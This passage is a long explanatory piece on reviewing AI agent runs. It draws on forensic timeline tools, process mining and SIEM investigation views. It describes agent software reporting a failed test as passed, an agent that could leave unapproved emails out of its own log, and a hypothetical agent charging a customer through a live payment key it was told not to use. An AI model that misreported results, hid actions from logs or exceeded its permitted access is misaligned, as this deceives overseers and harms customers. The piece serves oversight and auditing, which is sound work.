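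Each side of the ledger can reveal errors that the other misses. In one experiment, the agent software reported a failed test as passed to both the model and the record, so the ledger's model traffic also contained the false result. The process log contained the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and exposed all 11 false reports. However, the ledger doesn't check the prompts that the agent software writes, and it has only the exit code for a run's final tool output, which never goes back to the model. The tests involved five agent programs and runs of at most seven minutes, so the ledger's performance over a run of several days is unknown.

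A ledger also has to be out of reach of anyone with an interest in changing it. Each run took place on a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, so the agent software could not bypass the logging. An operator could still rewrite the ledger, and detecting that requires a copy held elsewhere. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger byte for byte. A reviewer investigating an operator should therefore ask the provider for its copies early.

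According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agent systems themselves can't tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls on those who deploy agents to protect their logs and make tampering evident. But a complete log may contain personal data and access credentials, which makes it a target.

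### Reporting a gap

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao, 2026) gives a method for stating conclusions when records are missing. Before opening any record, the reviewer fixes the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The reviewer then finds the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. Nian and colleagues proposed these three results for a single action, and Zhao extends them to a claim about many actions.

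In a hypothetical case, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows this to a claim that can be checked: before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had approved that recipient and that attachment. The agent writes one log, the approval server writes another, and the mail gateway records what it delivers.

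| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three logs agree on recipient and attachment, and the approval came first | Meets the policy |
| tx-23 | The agent's log has a confirmation in its chat window; the complete approval log has no approval | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no approval; the approval log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it; the agent's signed log doesn't contain it, and other people may use the same account | Undecidable |

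The violation by tx-23 alone is enough to contradict the claim about March, but the agent's log alone couldn't support the claim, even if every email in it had an approval. The agent could have sent an unapproved email and left it out, and the log would look the same as if that email had never been sent. To rule this out, the reviewer needs a record that the agent doesn't write and that would contain any such email, such as the gateway's log. Comparing the two logs in both directions then shows whether the logged emails went out and whether the agent's log is complete.

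For tx-31, the reviewer should name the missing record and say what question it would have answered. A report might read: "No surviving record contains an approval for tx-31. The approval log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so we cannot determine whether the email met the policy." Calling it a violation would be a mistake, since the approval may have existed. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping. Otherwise an operator could escape a bad result by losing the evidence. Zhao has not tested the method on real cases and does not say who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't show what happened.

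## Finding the few relevant entries among millions

Forensic examiners more often have too many records than too few. Plaso commonly produces timelines of several million entries, and Portland State University's course notes, *Timeline Analysis*, say one compromised Windows machine can hold tens of millions of timestamped records. An examiner reading one row a second for eight hours a day would need about 35 working days per million rows. In the OSDFIR post, Metz calls this *information overflow*. Variety makes the work harder because an analyst has to know what a registry write, a browser visit and a mail server's log line each mean, and the more kinds of entry there are, the easier it is to link two that only look related.

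### Working outward from a pivot

Hardly anyone reads a super-timeline from the beginning. Eric Huber, who led digital investigations at a large company, recommended on the SANS blog that examiners first use a narrower tool to find a date, then read the super-timeline around it. Suppose a company suspects an employee of taking documents on a USB stick. A program that reads only the registry can list the USB devices that have been connected to the machine. The examiner can then search the super-timeline for one of their names and start reading at the matching entries.

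A pivot is a known suspicious entry from which the investigator searches outward in time or by a shared user, file or address. It may come from a tip, a SIEM alert or a customer's complaint. The investigator reads a few minutes on either side and widens the window as long as the new rows help explain what happened. Hiding irrelevant sources shortens the list further, and tagging important rows keeps them easy to find when the filter changes.

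The documentation for Velociraptor (2024), a program for collecting evidence from many machines, includes an example in which detection rules run over the collected logs and a table counts the matches for each rule. One rule looks for somebody switching off Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, and it matches once in 2023 and once in 2024. The analyst uses the later match as the pivot and keeps only events after 12 September 2024. The analyst also limits the table to matches of high or critical severity and leaves out rules that usually match too often. The analyst admits that a real case would need a more thorough search for an earlier compromise. The 2023 match could be harmless or the same intruder's first visit.

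An investigator without a pivot can look for unusual amounts of activity. Autopsy, a free forensic program, draws a bar chart of how much happened in each period, which can show when somebody last used the computer. The chart doesn't show individual events, so it helps an investigator choose a period to examine, but not work out what happened in it.

Analysts can also filter out known background activity. Autopsy can leave out files whose hashes appear on a list of known files, such as those that come with Windows. Activity that repeats on a schedule is harder to judge. Metz's example of a command that ran just before an incident shows why an analyst should compare the suspicious hour with the same hour on other days. If the command runs every night, it probably didn't cause something that happened on only one night. But intruders also use schedulers, so an analyst should check what a nightly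 job does before hiding it.

### Full or targeted collection

An examiner can cut the volume earlier by extracting only some of the sources. Rob Lee argued for this in another SANS post, which describes newcomers staring "glassy-eyed" at a full super-timeline. His example is a Microsoft web server that somebody may have attacked through the web at an unknown time. The examiner extracts three sources (the Windows file table, the web server's logs and the event logs) and limits the output to a date range. *Timeline2GUI* (Debinski, Mohan and Breitinger, 2019) uses Carvey's names for these smaller lists. A micro timeline draws on a few sources, and a nano timeline may come from a single log. Both kinds are quick to produce and easier to read.

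The objection to the smaller timeline is that the examiner has to know in advance where the answer will be. In Metz's case of the reinstalled operating system, Lee's three sources would also have missed the few journal entries that dated the break-in. The timeline would have shown no sign of the intruder's arrival, and nothing in it would have warned the examiner that entries were missing.

An examiner can also learn from a full timeline about artifacts that few people would have thought to target. While reading one, Huber noticed new access times on the sound files that Windows plays when somebody plugs in or removes a USB device. Those times are evidence of a USB connection.

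An examiner can remove a filter that hides the wrong rows, but a journal that nobody copied may be gone by the time its importance is clear. It therefore makes sense to copy the whole disk and build a targeted timeline for a quick answer while Plaso processes everything else. With hundreds of machines this is rarely practical, so the investigator has to rely on targeted collection and should at least write down which sources are missing.

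### Combining entries into higher-level events

Filtering leaves fewer rows, but each one still describes a tiny change. Hargreaves and Patterson (2012) automated the step from such rows to statements like "somebody connected a USB stick". They call the rows low-level events and the statements high-level events, which correspond to timeline entries and inferred events. Their prototype works in four steps:

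1. It extracts the entries into a database and stores with each one where it came from, such as a line in a log, a byte offset in a registry file, or a database query and row number.
2. Small programs called analysers scan the entries. Each looks for the pattern that one kind of high-level event leaves.
3. The analyser notes which parts of the pattern it found (supporting artefacts) and which it looked for and didn't find (contradictory artefacts).
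4. It writes a high-level event with references to the entries, so that an examiner can go from the statement back to the original data.

The creation of a user account on Windows 7 is a simple example. An invented account called backup2 might leave these entries:

| What the analyser looks for | Time |
|---|---|
| An entry for backup2 in the part of the registry that lists accounts | 02:14:07 |
| Creation of the folder C:\Users\backup2 | 02:31:50 |
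| Creation of the settings file NTUSER.DAT in that folder | 02:31:50 |

All three artefacts are present, so the analyser correctly reports a new account. Windows normally creates the folder and the settings file when a user first logs in, so the rows also indicate that somebody used the account 17 minutes after it was created. A summary that reads "account backup2 created, 02:14:07" omits that login. If nobody had logged in, the analyser would have listed the missing folder and settings file as contradictory evidence, although the account would have been real but unused.

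In *The Potential for Cross-Drive Analysis Using Automated Digital Forensic Timelines*, Patterson and Hargreaves ran the prototype on three invented cases. They carried out the suspects' actions on virtual Windows 7 machines, then filtered the resulting high-level events by keyword.

| Case | Low-level events | High-level events | After the keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden USB stick in an office with four computers | Just over 2.6 million | 298 | 5, for "usb" |
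| Photographs missing from a phone's memory card | Just over 0.5 million | 112 | Not reported |
| Four suspects who may have planned a riot over Skype | Just over 2.9 million | 672 | 8, for "skype contact request" |

In the USB case, four of the five remaining events were left over from building the virtual machines. The fifth was the connection of a Freecom stick to Computer 2, with references to the supporting line in the device installation log and the supporting registry location. In the Skype case, the eight contact requests showed that three of the suspects were in touch before the riot and that the fourth joined them only afterwards.

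These reductions are large, but merging entries accounts for little of them. The USB case used 32 analysers and produced 298 high-level events. Even if each event drew on ten entries, together they would cover about 3,000, or roughly 0.1% of the total. The summary omits the rest because no analyser matched them. It would also omit an intruder's action that fit none of the 32 patterns, much as a timeline omits a chat app's messages when Plaso has no parser for them. Patterson and Hargreaves also say that their disks were small, with little background noise, and that the USB case was too simple to be a thorough test.

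Grouping can also join entries that don't belong together, as mactime did when it rounded times to the second. To prevent this, Metz recommends that grouping methods use the full precision of the stored times and, preferably, supporting evidence from another source such as the USN journal.

Other researchers have tried different ways of grouping entries. Esposito and Peterson's *Analysis of Forensic Super Timelines* used queries that extract and connect related artifacts, reducing a simulated incident from hundreds of thousands of artifacts to a few hundred or fewer. James and Gladyshev's *Automated Inference of Past Action Instances in Digital Investigations* (2014) used signatures, the patterns of traces that an action leaves, to detect several occurrences of the same user action. *Automated Artefact Relevancy Determination from Artefact Metadata and Associated Timeline Events* (2020) groups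 entries by file, searching Plaso's output for each file's current and earlier names to build a separate timeline. This helps investigators follow one document, but could combine the histories of two files with the same name.

Practical obstacles have limited the use of such tools. Debinski and colleagues point out that Hargreaves and Patterson's prototype uses its own extraction code, which duplicates much of what log2timeline does and makes the prototype useless to people who already have a Plaso timeline. Another method, which describes events in a formal vocabulary so that software can reason about them, took about three hours to process 20,000 entries. At that speed, a million entries would take more than six days.

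### Process mining

An analyser finds only what its author described beforehand. Process mining instead derives the usual sequences of events from the data. Companies use it to learn how work actually moves through their systems, such as how an order passes from sale to delivery. It needs a case identifier, such as an order number, to group related records, and a forensic timeline has none. *Forensic event reconstruction with process mining* (Adila, Studiawan and Breitinger, 2026) describes a way to supply one automatically.

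Their program takes a Plaso timeline and keeps only the time and message of each entry. Drain, a log-parsing method, then replaces variable parts, such as numbers and internet addresses, with placeholders, so that a thousand failed logins become a thousand copies of one template. The program searches for *episodes*, sequences of templates that recur within a short time, and uses them to assign entries to cases. The user chooses how long a sequence may last and how often it must occur. A process-mining algorithm turns the cases into a flow diagram, and the program then compares the recorded sequences (traces) with the diagram.

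Two scores measure the result. Fitness is the share of recorded traces that the diagram can reproduce:

fitness = captured traces / traces in the log

Precision is the share of the diagram's possible traces that really occurred, so a diagram that allows almost anything scores badly:

precision = captured traces / traces the diagram allows

Adila and colleagues tried four algorithms with various settings on three incidents. The two from 2019 come from the same public disk image of a compromised Linux web server, and the third comes from a collection of test images published by NIST. The best results were these:

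| Incident | Period examined | Best algorithm | Fitness | Precision | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder gaining administrator rights, 2019 | 10 minutes | Heuristics Miner | 1.000 | 0.981 | 5 |
| Password guessing against a remote login service, 2019 | 8 minutes | Inductive Miner | 1.000 | 0.963 | 61 |
| Keylogger run by a scheduled job, 2023 | 11 minutes 42 seconds | Inductive Miner | 1.000 | 0.913 | 19 |

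In one trace from the first incident, somebody gives the account "mail" an interactive shell, which a mail service doesn't need, then changes its password and adds it to the group of users who may act as administrator. A routine cleanup job for the web software appears in the middle of this sequence only because it ran at that time.

The algorithm built each diagram from the same traces that it then had to reproduce, so a fitness of 1.000 means that the diagram summarises the log well. It doesn't measure whether the traces correctly separate the attack from everything else, and the cleanup job suggests that the separation is imperfect. In the keylogger case, one trace contains several lines about synchronising the clock, an edit to the list of scheduled jobs, and a local email to the administrator. Adila and colleagues suggest that the email may have carried the keylogger's results. But the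 Linux scheduler normally mails a job's output to its owner, so the email could be routine.

The researchers also chose the periods knowing when the incidents happened. In a real case, finding those ten minutes takes most of the effort. In the eight-minute period, requiring fewer than eight repetitions made the search for episodes impractically slow with longer windows. The settings need manual tuning, and small changes can noticeably alter the result. The researchers haven't yet compared the method with other ways of reconstructing events.

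The method looks for repeated sequences of events, but an investigation often depends on something that happened once. It suits detecting password guessing, where requiring a sequence to occur nine times gave the best result. For the intruder who gained administrator rights, any threshold above one produced only single-event episodes, which show no order. The threshold therefore had to be one, so a sequence didn't need to repeat.

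### Searching and annotating together in Timesketch

Someone still has to record which entries mattered and why, whatever method reduced the list. Debinski and colleagues found that in 2018 analysts commonly exported the timeline to a text file and loaded it into an Excel template that coloured certain rows. This leaves each analyst with a private copy, and an Excel sheet holds only about a million rows.

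Timesketch, an open-source program hosted by Google, puts the timeline on a server where a team can work on it. According to LinuxLinks' *timesketch collaborative forensic timeline analysis*, an investigation, called a sketch, can combine several timelines, and everyone with access can search them all at once. Analysts can star, label or comment on an entry. A context query retrieves the events around a chosen entry, which automates the first step in searching outward from a pivot.

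Analyzers are small programs that label entries or add information to them. Metz's examples include looking up what the team already knows about an internet address, finding domain names that closely resemble the organisation's own, and working out an account's usual login hours so that unusual ones stand out. Timesketch can also apply Sigma rules, detection rules in a format that many security tools share. Metz warns that an analyzer's logic depends on the tool's data model, the data in the case and the question the author had in mind, so an analyst should know all three before relying on its labels.

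Saved searches and stories help a later reader most. A saved search records how an analyst arrived at a set of rows, so a colleague can rerun it and see what it excluded. A story is a written account of the investigation. SourceForge describes it as a way for teams to share their findings without losing the trail back to the raw data. An ordinary report might say "the intruder created the account at 02:14" and leave the reader to find the evidence, while a story can keep the supporting rows near the claim.

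Debinski and colleagues had trouble installing Timesketch on Windows in 2018 and found it slow to load large files. Google has updated the interface and analyzers frequently since then, according to the program's change log, *Releases*, so their experience is a poor guide to how it performs now.

### Evidence that timelines help investigators

Few studies have tested whether any of this makes investigators faster or more accurate. The best-known one is by Olsson and Boldt (2009), who built CyberForensic TimeLab, a prototype that indexes evidence by time and plots it on a visual timeline. People who tried both the prototype and a modern commercial tool finished sooner with the prototype, were more accurate, made fewer errors, and found it more intuitive. Guðjónsson quoted the times from this study, 14 minutes with the prototype and 45 with the commercial tool.

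Olsson and Boldt call the test preliminary. They built one of the two tools they compared, and the tools differ in more than how they display time, so we can't attribute all of the 31 minutes to the timeline. According to Debinski and colleagues, the prototype's code had gone more than six years without an update by 2018, which makes a repeat of the test unlikely.

Later user studies are small or measure something else. In *Web History Visualisation for Forensic Investigations*, three professional investigators did the same tasks with *Webscavator*, a program that charts a person's web history, and with a popular text-based tool. With so few people, differences in skill can easily outweigh differences between the tools. Hales (2017) argues in *Visualisation of Device Datasets to Assist Digital Forensic Investigation* that long text lists hide patterns over time. That is plausible, but a preference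 for charts isn't evidence that they lead to better conclusions.

Debinski and colleagues mention a timeline widget that became very slow with more than 200 items, a tiny fraction of a super-timeline. Such a chart is useful only after somebody has decided which items to show. Edwards (2011) took the more practical approach of putting log2timeline's output in a database, with a summary view from which the examiner can open the details.

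### Reducing a long agent run

An agent's transcript is much shorter than a super-timeline, with perhaps a few thousand tool calls in a night's work. But its rows can be very long, and the operating system's records of the same night may run to millions of entries. The reviewer, like the forensic examiner, has to find the few that are relevant. There is little published work on how to do this for agents, so what follows applies forensic practice by analogy.

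The best pivots are actions that affected something outside the agent's own workspace. They are comparatively rare, and another party often has a record of them:

| Action | What to look for | Where another record may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting | Changes outside the working folder, or to shared data | File-system or database log |
| Sending a message | Emails, posts, uploads, comments on a code change | Mail gateway, proxy or receiving service |
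| Using a credential | Passwords and keys, above all the first use of each | Log of the service that accepted it |
| Spending money | Purchases, payments, rented computers | Statement from the payment provider |

Suppose Dana asks an agent to move her shop to a new payment provider overnight, using only the provider's test system, where no real money moves. By morning the transcript contains 4,000 tool calls: 2,600 that read or search files, 900 builds and tests, 380 edits, 90 web pages, and 30 that sent a message, spent money or used the payment key. A customer complains that she was charged at 03:12 for something she never ordered.

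The reviewer starts with the 30 calls and finds that one use of the key, at 03:12, went to the live system. Reading back a few minutes, the reviewer finds that at 03:09, after a failed test, the agent restored an old copy of the settings file that contained the live address. To find out why the address was there, the reviewer could keep reading back, but that would mean going through hundreds of test runs. Searching for the name of the settings file is quicker, and it leads to an entry at 22:41, when the agent made that copy from a sample in the provider's setup guide. The mistake happened four and a half hours before the charge, so a reviewer searching only by time would probably have stopped too soon.

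Tool names are unreliable for finding such pivots. An agent with a shell can send a file with an ordinary command, and a request that looks like a download can carry data out in its URL. The reviewer should therefore search the arguments of shell commands and web requests as well as calls to tools named "email" or "pay", and compare the results with the proxy's log.

Rows for repeated calls are the easiest to combine. From 01:10:00 the agent checked every 30 seconds whether a build had finished, 118 times, and the answer was always "running". One row can replace these, such as "118 status checks, 01:10:00 to 02:08:30, same answer". This is safe because the calls had the same arguments and results, they couldn't change anything, and no action between them could have changed the answer. The row should also give the longest gap between two checks, since a ten-minute pause could matter, and keep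 the identifiers of all 118 calls.

Collapsing repeated rows would be wrong for the test suite. If the agent ran one command forty times and edited the code between runs, each row records a test of a different version, and the one run with an unusual error may explain everything after it. Payments are the extreme case, because three identical requests after two timeouts may be one charge or three. A reviewer should never collapse them without checking the provider's records.

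Entries from agents are easier to group by task than entries from ordinary computers. Adila and colleagues had to guess which entries belonged together, but agent software usually gives each session, run and tool call its own identifier. A reviewer can use these to collect everything that followed one instruction from Dana, including the work of subagents. The agent's own headings for its steps are less dependable. A group labelled "tested refunds" might contain no successful test, so the label should come from the calls inside it. Metz also suggests that a timeline isn't always the best display, and a tree showing which agent started which may be clearer for a run with many subagents.

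A forensic examiner can discard standard Windows files by their hashes, but nobody has a comparable list of harmless agent actions, and an agent may act differently each time it gets the same request. A reviewer can still hide the agent software's own housekeeping, such as index updates, as long as later readers can see the filter and turn it off.

The full record also has to stay available because the question may change. Dana's reviewer had good reason to hide the 2,600 calls that read or searched files when the question was about a charge. If the next question is whether the agent opened customers' card details, those calls are the evidence, and later messages and web requests show where the details could have gone.

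## Investigation views in security monitoring systems

Dana's reviewer had one complaint to explain and one night of records to search, while a security analyst faces a queue that rarely empties. Each item in it may be an intrusion or a false alarm. Analysts usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's networks and machines for signs of a break-in. Their main tool is the security information and event management system, or SIEM. SIEM makers have long dealt with problems that agent reviewers now share, such as picking out the few records a person should read and saving that person's reasoning for the next reviewer.

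### From log lines to incidents

Firewalls, servers, laptops and cloud services send their records to a SIEM as they run, so an analyst can search them together without seizing a machine. But somebody has to choose and connect the sources in advance. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. Those who monitored other companies' networks had only the logs the customer agreed to share. One public-sector SOC had no SIEM, so its analysts had to open each system's logs separately.

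Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, list four steps between a log line and an alert in the SOC they studied:

1. Normalisation gives records from different products the same field names, known as a common schema. One firewall may store a sender's address as "src" and another as "source_ip", and after this step a single search finds both.
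2. Enrichment adds facts from elsewhere, such as what a machine is for.
3. Rule matching picks out records that meet a condition somebody has written down, such as a connection to an address that criminals are known to use.
4. Temporal correlation connects matches that lie close together in time.

In six cases from this SOC's daily work, more than 30,000 records led to 24 alerts. In one of them, 31,518 records of Windows testing its internet connection produced only two alerts.

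Many systems then group related alerts into an incident. An incident may omit activity that no rule matched, so Microsoft overstates when it says that an incident contains the full story of an attack. Microsoft says that an alert opens a new incident if it resembles no other alert within a certain period, and joins an existing incident if it is sufficiently related to the alerts there. The exact criteria are proprietary. Grouping across products works best when the products identify a user or machine in the same way, which Microsoft calls having strong identifiers in common.

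### Two products compared

Microsoft's SIEM is Sentinel, which analysts increasingly use through the Defender portal, a website that combines Microsoft's security products. Splunk's rival product, Enterprise Security, changed much of its vocabulary with version 8. "Incident Review" became "Analyst Queue" and "risk object" became "entity" (Splunk, 2025), so readers of older case notes need both sets of terms.

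| What the analyst needs | Microsoft Defender portal | Splunk Enterprise Security 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A single item to check | Alert | Finding |
| Related items together | Incident, which the software assembles | Investigation, to which an analyst can add findings |
| Order of events | Alerts listed by time, and a graph that replays them | Timeline of findings and investigations in the queue |
| One user or machine | Page for each user or machine | Entity, meaning any identity, asset, user or device |
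| Notes and evidence | Comments, tasks, attachments and linked search results | Notes with text, images, attachments and web addresses |

The products differ most in who groups the alerts or findings. The Defender portal groups alerts into incidents automatically, and an analyst who disagrees can move an alert to another incident. In Enterprise Security, Splunk describes an analyst selecting findings in the queue and adding them to an investigation. Automatic grouping saves time, but analysts may accept a connection they would not have made themselves.

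### One alert from arrival to closure

Suppose Dana's company uses Microsoft's products. At 02:31 one night, her account signs in to the company's file service from an IP address it has never used. Starting at 02:40, it downloads 612 customer invoices in four minutes. The records of the sign-in and downloads reach Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring system, a little later and keep their original times.

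Two rules raise alerts, one for sign-ins from unfamiliar addresses and one for more than 500 downloads by one account within five minutes. Both alerts involve Dana's account, so the software puts them in the same incident. The portal gives a reason for linking them, but the full logic is secret, so an analyst can't check why some other alert isn't in the incident.

At nine o'clock an analyst opens the incident and sees a graph that connects the account, the unfamiliar address and the file service. Microsoft calls this graph the attack story, and the analyst can play its alerts in order. Another tab gives each suspicious item a verdict of malicious, suspicious or clean, which needs checking, as Plaso's tags do.

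The analyst can also ask for the "blast radius" of Dana's account, a map of the critical systems an intruder could reach from it. The map shows possible paths of up to seven steps and is not evidence that anyone took one. It leaves out whatever the analyst has no permission to see, so two colleagues may get different maps of the same incident.

The page for Dana's account gives more history. Microsoft divides it into basic facts, a timeline and a panel of insights about behaviour. The timeline contains alerts, bookmarks, anomalies and "activities", which are summaries of notable records. The software finds anomalies by comparing an account with its own past, with similar accounts and with the whole organisation. Dana has never downloaded anything at night, so an anomaly appears. The 612 downloads might appear as a single row without file names. The insights usually link to the search behind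 them, so an analyst can check how the software produced a chart.

The analyst searches the file service's own records and finds that a script on a rented server downloaded every invoice. The analyst phones Dana, who explains that she told an AI agent to sort last year's invoices and gave it her login. The analyst links the search results to the incident, writes down what Dana said and closes the incident as harmless.

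| View | What it shows in Dana's case | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Incident queue | One incident with two alerts | Records that matched no rule, and incidents that an automation rule suppressed |
| Attack story | The connection between account, address and file service | Ordinary activity between the alerts |
| Page for the account | Downloads at an unusual hour | Whether Dana or a program was using the account |
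| Search of the raw records | Each file, its time and the address | Anything the file service doesn't send |
| Comments and linked results | The reason for closing | Searches that found nothing, unless the analyst mentioned them |

Merging incidents can separate comments from the alerts they explain. When the software merges two incidents, it moves the alerts from one into the other and closes the empty incident. Moving the comments too is still a preview feature. Without it, a reader has to open the old incident in the Azure portal to read them, and Microsoft will stop supporting Sentinel there after 31 March 2027. The software doesn't merge incidents that belong to different analysts or that analysts have classified differently. Two people can therefore work on halves of the same problem in separate incidents that each look complete.

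For work that spans several incidents, Microsoft offers a case, which links the incidents and holds tasks, comments, attachments and an automatic log of changes. Analysts can include a search or a table of results in a comment, but they don't have to. A comment like "Checked with Dana, fine" gives a later reader nothing to test. Including the search is better because the reader can rerun it, but only while the SIEM still has the records, so the analyst should also save the results for important findings.

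### False alarms and missing context

Analysts close most alerts without finding an attack. In the study by Alahmadi and colleagues, a lead analyst said that 99% of the alarms in their security operations center were false positives and that somebody still had to look at them. The study's title uses this figure, but it is one analyst's statement, not a measured rate. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. One respondent found a real threat in one in 100 alerts, and another in 50 of 200.

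The interviews suggest that "false positive" covers two things. A *false alarm* has no security-related event behind it. A *benign trigger* does match its rule, but has a legitimate cause. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java is right every time, but a customer who needs the old version for its business will always ignore the alarm. The researchers conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. Some rules are badly written. One customer sold a type of folding table called a "drop table", and each sale set off an alarm because those words are also a database command that deletes data. Rewriting the rule would fix this, but judging a benign trigger takes someone who knows the organisation.

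This distinction may explain why *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), an earlier interview study, had the opposite finding. Alahmadi and colleagues report that practitioners in that study did not regard false positives as a major problem, but those practitioners may not have counted benign triggers as false positives. Neither study establishes how common each type is. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers, mostly at European security firms, and asked for opinions instead of counting alerts.

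The missing context is often mundane. One team investigated a surge of network test messages until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Another was surprised that a customer's traffic stopped every Friday, which was not a working day there. Practitioners in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) also said that they often can't classify an alert without knowing what a machine is for and whether the traffic is part of normal business. One practitioner wanted reports to show what had changed.

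More data doesn't always help. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts six real cases from their own SOC, along with their usual tools and 30 minutes. For each case, they had to say whether the alarm was genuine and explain why. They were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but gave an acceptable explanation for only 22 of the 60. Eleven of the 12 recognised that some developers' traffic was harmless, but only one could explain the alarm. Many complained of missing information, although nearly all of it, such as a machine's role or an address's owner, was in the logs or the company's list of equipment.

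The researchers infer that analysts often decide by intuition. That seems right, but five minutes per case is little time to write a good explanation, and repeating the security software's verdict didn't count as one. The paper lists one case as a false alarm and calls it a true alarm in a footnote, though leaving it out barely changes the results. Experience didn't guarantee good explanations. The people who did best compared several log fields with the equipment list and looked for related activity, which someone reviewing agents can also do.

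*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate some of this context gathering with an AI agent. Two researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC for 14 months and built an agent that investigates an alert and drafts the report. In a typical investigation, the agent checks the reputation of an outside address, finds which internal address contacted it, looks up which machine had that internal address at the time, and then finds the machine's owner. Its tools can only read data. During the last four months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, the records in which a SOC tracks its alerts.

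Analysts hardly used the agent at first. It reported its search results as text, and although the text was correct, analysts knew that a model can make things up and would have had to repeat every search to check the results. They brought it three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then had the software take a screenshot of the page behind each search, which gave analysts evidence that the model hadn't written. Analysts brought it 105 tickets over about the next nine weeks. Growing familiarity may explain some of the increase, but analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those tickets.

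The analysts trusted the agent's judgement less than its evidence. At least part of the draft reached the final report in 98 tickets, but the analysts agreed with its verdict in only 72. Of the 40 alerts that the agent called uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule about a type of network tunnel that students at the university commonly set up. The analysts knew this, but the agent had no tool that could provide this information. The study doesn't measure whose verdicts were right, because the analysts had read the agent's draft before they decided.

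### Handover between shifts

An incident can last for weeks, so someone else usually has to continue the work. For *Passing the Baton*, Kent, Tuptuk and Becker (2026) interviewed six members of incident response teams in four countries about how they hand over. Several used the handover note mainly to direct colleagues to the tickets, which hold the technical details. None of the participants who discussed training described a formal course in writing these notes. New analysts learned by watching senior colleagues, and the notes varied a lot. Some beginners recorded everything, while others left out whatever had produced no results.

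Notes also go out of date quickly. One participant said that something written at nine might have changed by half past. Others described tired colleagues rushing the note at the end of a 12-hour shift. After an incident has run for three days and nights, a newcomer has six notes to read, and one participant had noticed that people start to ignore the older ones. A participant suggested an entry that stays in every new handover until somebody removes it. That seems useful for agent runs of several days, where the instruction that matters may be at the start of the record.

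Participants particularly valued the parts of a draft template that asked for reasons, such as why the team considered an alert a false positive. If the software has no place for these reasons, the next team can see what their colleagues concluded but not why. Microsoft and Splunk both provide a place for notes. Microsoft suggests adding tasks to an incident at a change of shift, and its tasks have closing notes to support a later review. Splunk lets an administrator require a note when somebody assigns a finding to an analyst, but the note may not contain a reason. The study had only six participants, so it is a source of ideas but can't show how often any of these problems occur.

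### Telling an agent from its user

The analyst investigating Dana's account needed a phone call because the account's page didn't distinguish her actions from her agent's. An agent that signs in with Dana's password appears under her account. Sentinel's documentation lists pages for user accounts, machines, internet addresses, cloud resources and connected devices, but none for AI agents.

The rented server was a clue in this case, because if the agent had run on Dana's laptop, the address and the machine would have matched hers too. The speed of the downloads suggests that a program made them, but not which program or who instructed it.

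The Defender portal records its own automation better. Its log of each incident includes steps taken by people, automation rules and agents, and readers can filter it by who took them. When the software merges two incidents, the activity history lists "Microsoft Defender XDR - alert correlation" as the actor, so readers won't mistake the merge for a colleague's work.

A company can do something similar by giving each agent its own account. The page for that account then shows only what the agent did, and the company can block the agent without locking Dana out. Separate accounts also keep the agent's activity out of the past behaviour that Dana's account is compared with. If an agent regularly downloads hundreds of files at night through Dana's account, an intruder who does the same with her password will look normal.

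A separate account for the agent still doesn't identify the person who gave the instruction. If five people use the same agent, or Dana starts three sessions at once, the log shows all the actions under one name. Each record therefore needs to identify the agent, the person it is working for and the session. The agent software has this information, but the file service can log it only if the agent sends it with each request. The SIEM's common schema also needs fields for it, or it may be lost when the SIEM imports the record.

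If that isn't possible, the company can send the agent's tool calls to the SIEM. Somebody has to match each product's fields to the schema, much as a Plaso plugin does. Sentinel allows custom searches to add activities to an account's timeline, so the tool calls could appear beside the sign-ins and downloads, where an analyst could pair them. A download at 02:41 that matches a call in the agent's transcript is probably the agent's. One without a matching call may be Dana's or an intruder's, and deserves a closer look. The transcript must be complete for this to work, because if the agent software failed to save a call, the agent's own download would look like somebody else's.

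The study by Banstola and colleagues shows the same confusion in written work. Analysts file reports under their own names, but in 35 of the 108 tickets the text was the agent's, word for word. In 26 tickets the analyst had deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain. Someone who read only the ticket would see a confident human judgement. The researchers could tell the agent's work from the analyst's only by comparing the finished tickets with the drafts, tool calls, raw tool results and instruction version that the agent's software had kept.

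### When every action is permitted

Alerts are useful entry points only if a rule matches what went wrong, and SIEM rules mostly describe attacks. The mistaken charge at 03:12 during the move to the new payment provider would probably have matched none, because the agent used a valid key to contact the company's own provider from a machine where it was supposed to run. Security teams already know a milder version of this problem from intruders who, as Heinzl and Nissl note, pass for administrators by using a system's own tools. An analyst can still look for the intruder's purpose, but an agent that makes an honest mistake is trying to do its job.

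The charge was wrong because Dana had said to use only the test system, and a SIEM doesn't receive that instruction. Before the run, somebody could write a rule that raises an alert for any request to the live payment address during the session. This would take a few minutes, and the rule would have fired at 03:12. But such rules cover only the limits that somebody thought to state. For example, if the agent may delete old drafts and deletes the wrong folder of drafts, its command looks just like the right one.

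A broad rule, such as one that raises an alert for every file an agent deletes, would fire throughout an ordinary build, and nearly all of its alerts would be benign triggers. The practitioners Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed thought most highly of rules that combined several sources and that they had written for their own organisation. For agents, such a rule might fire only when a deletion is outside the working folder and was not approved beforehand.

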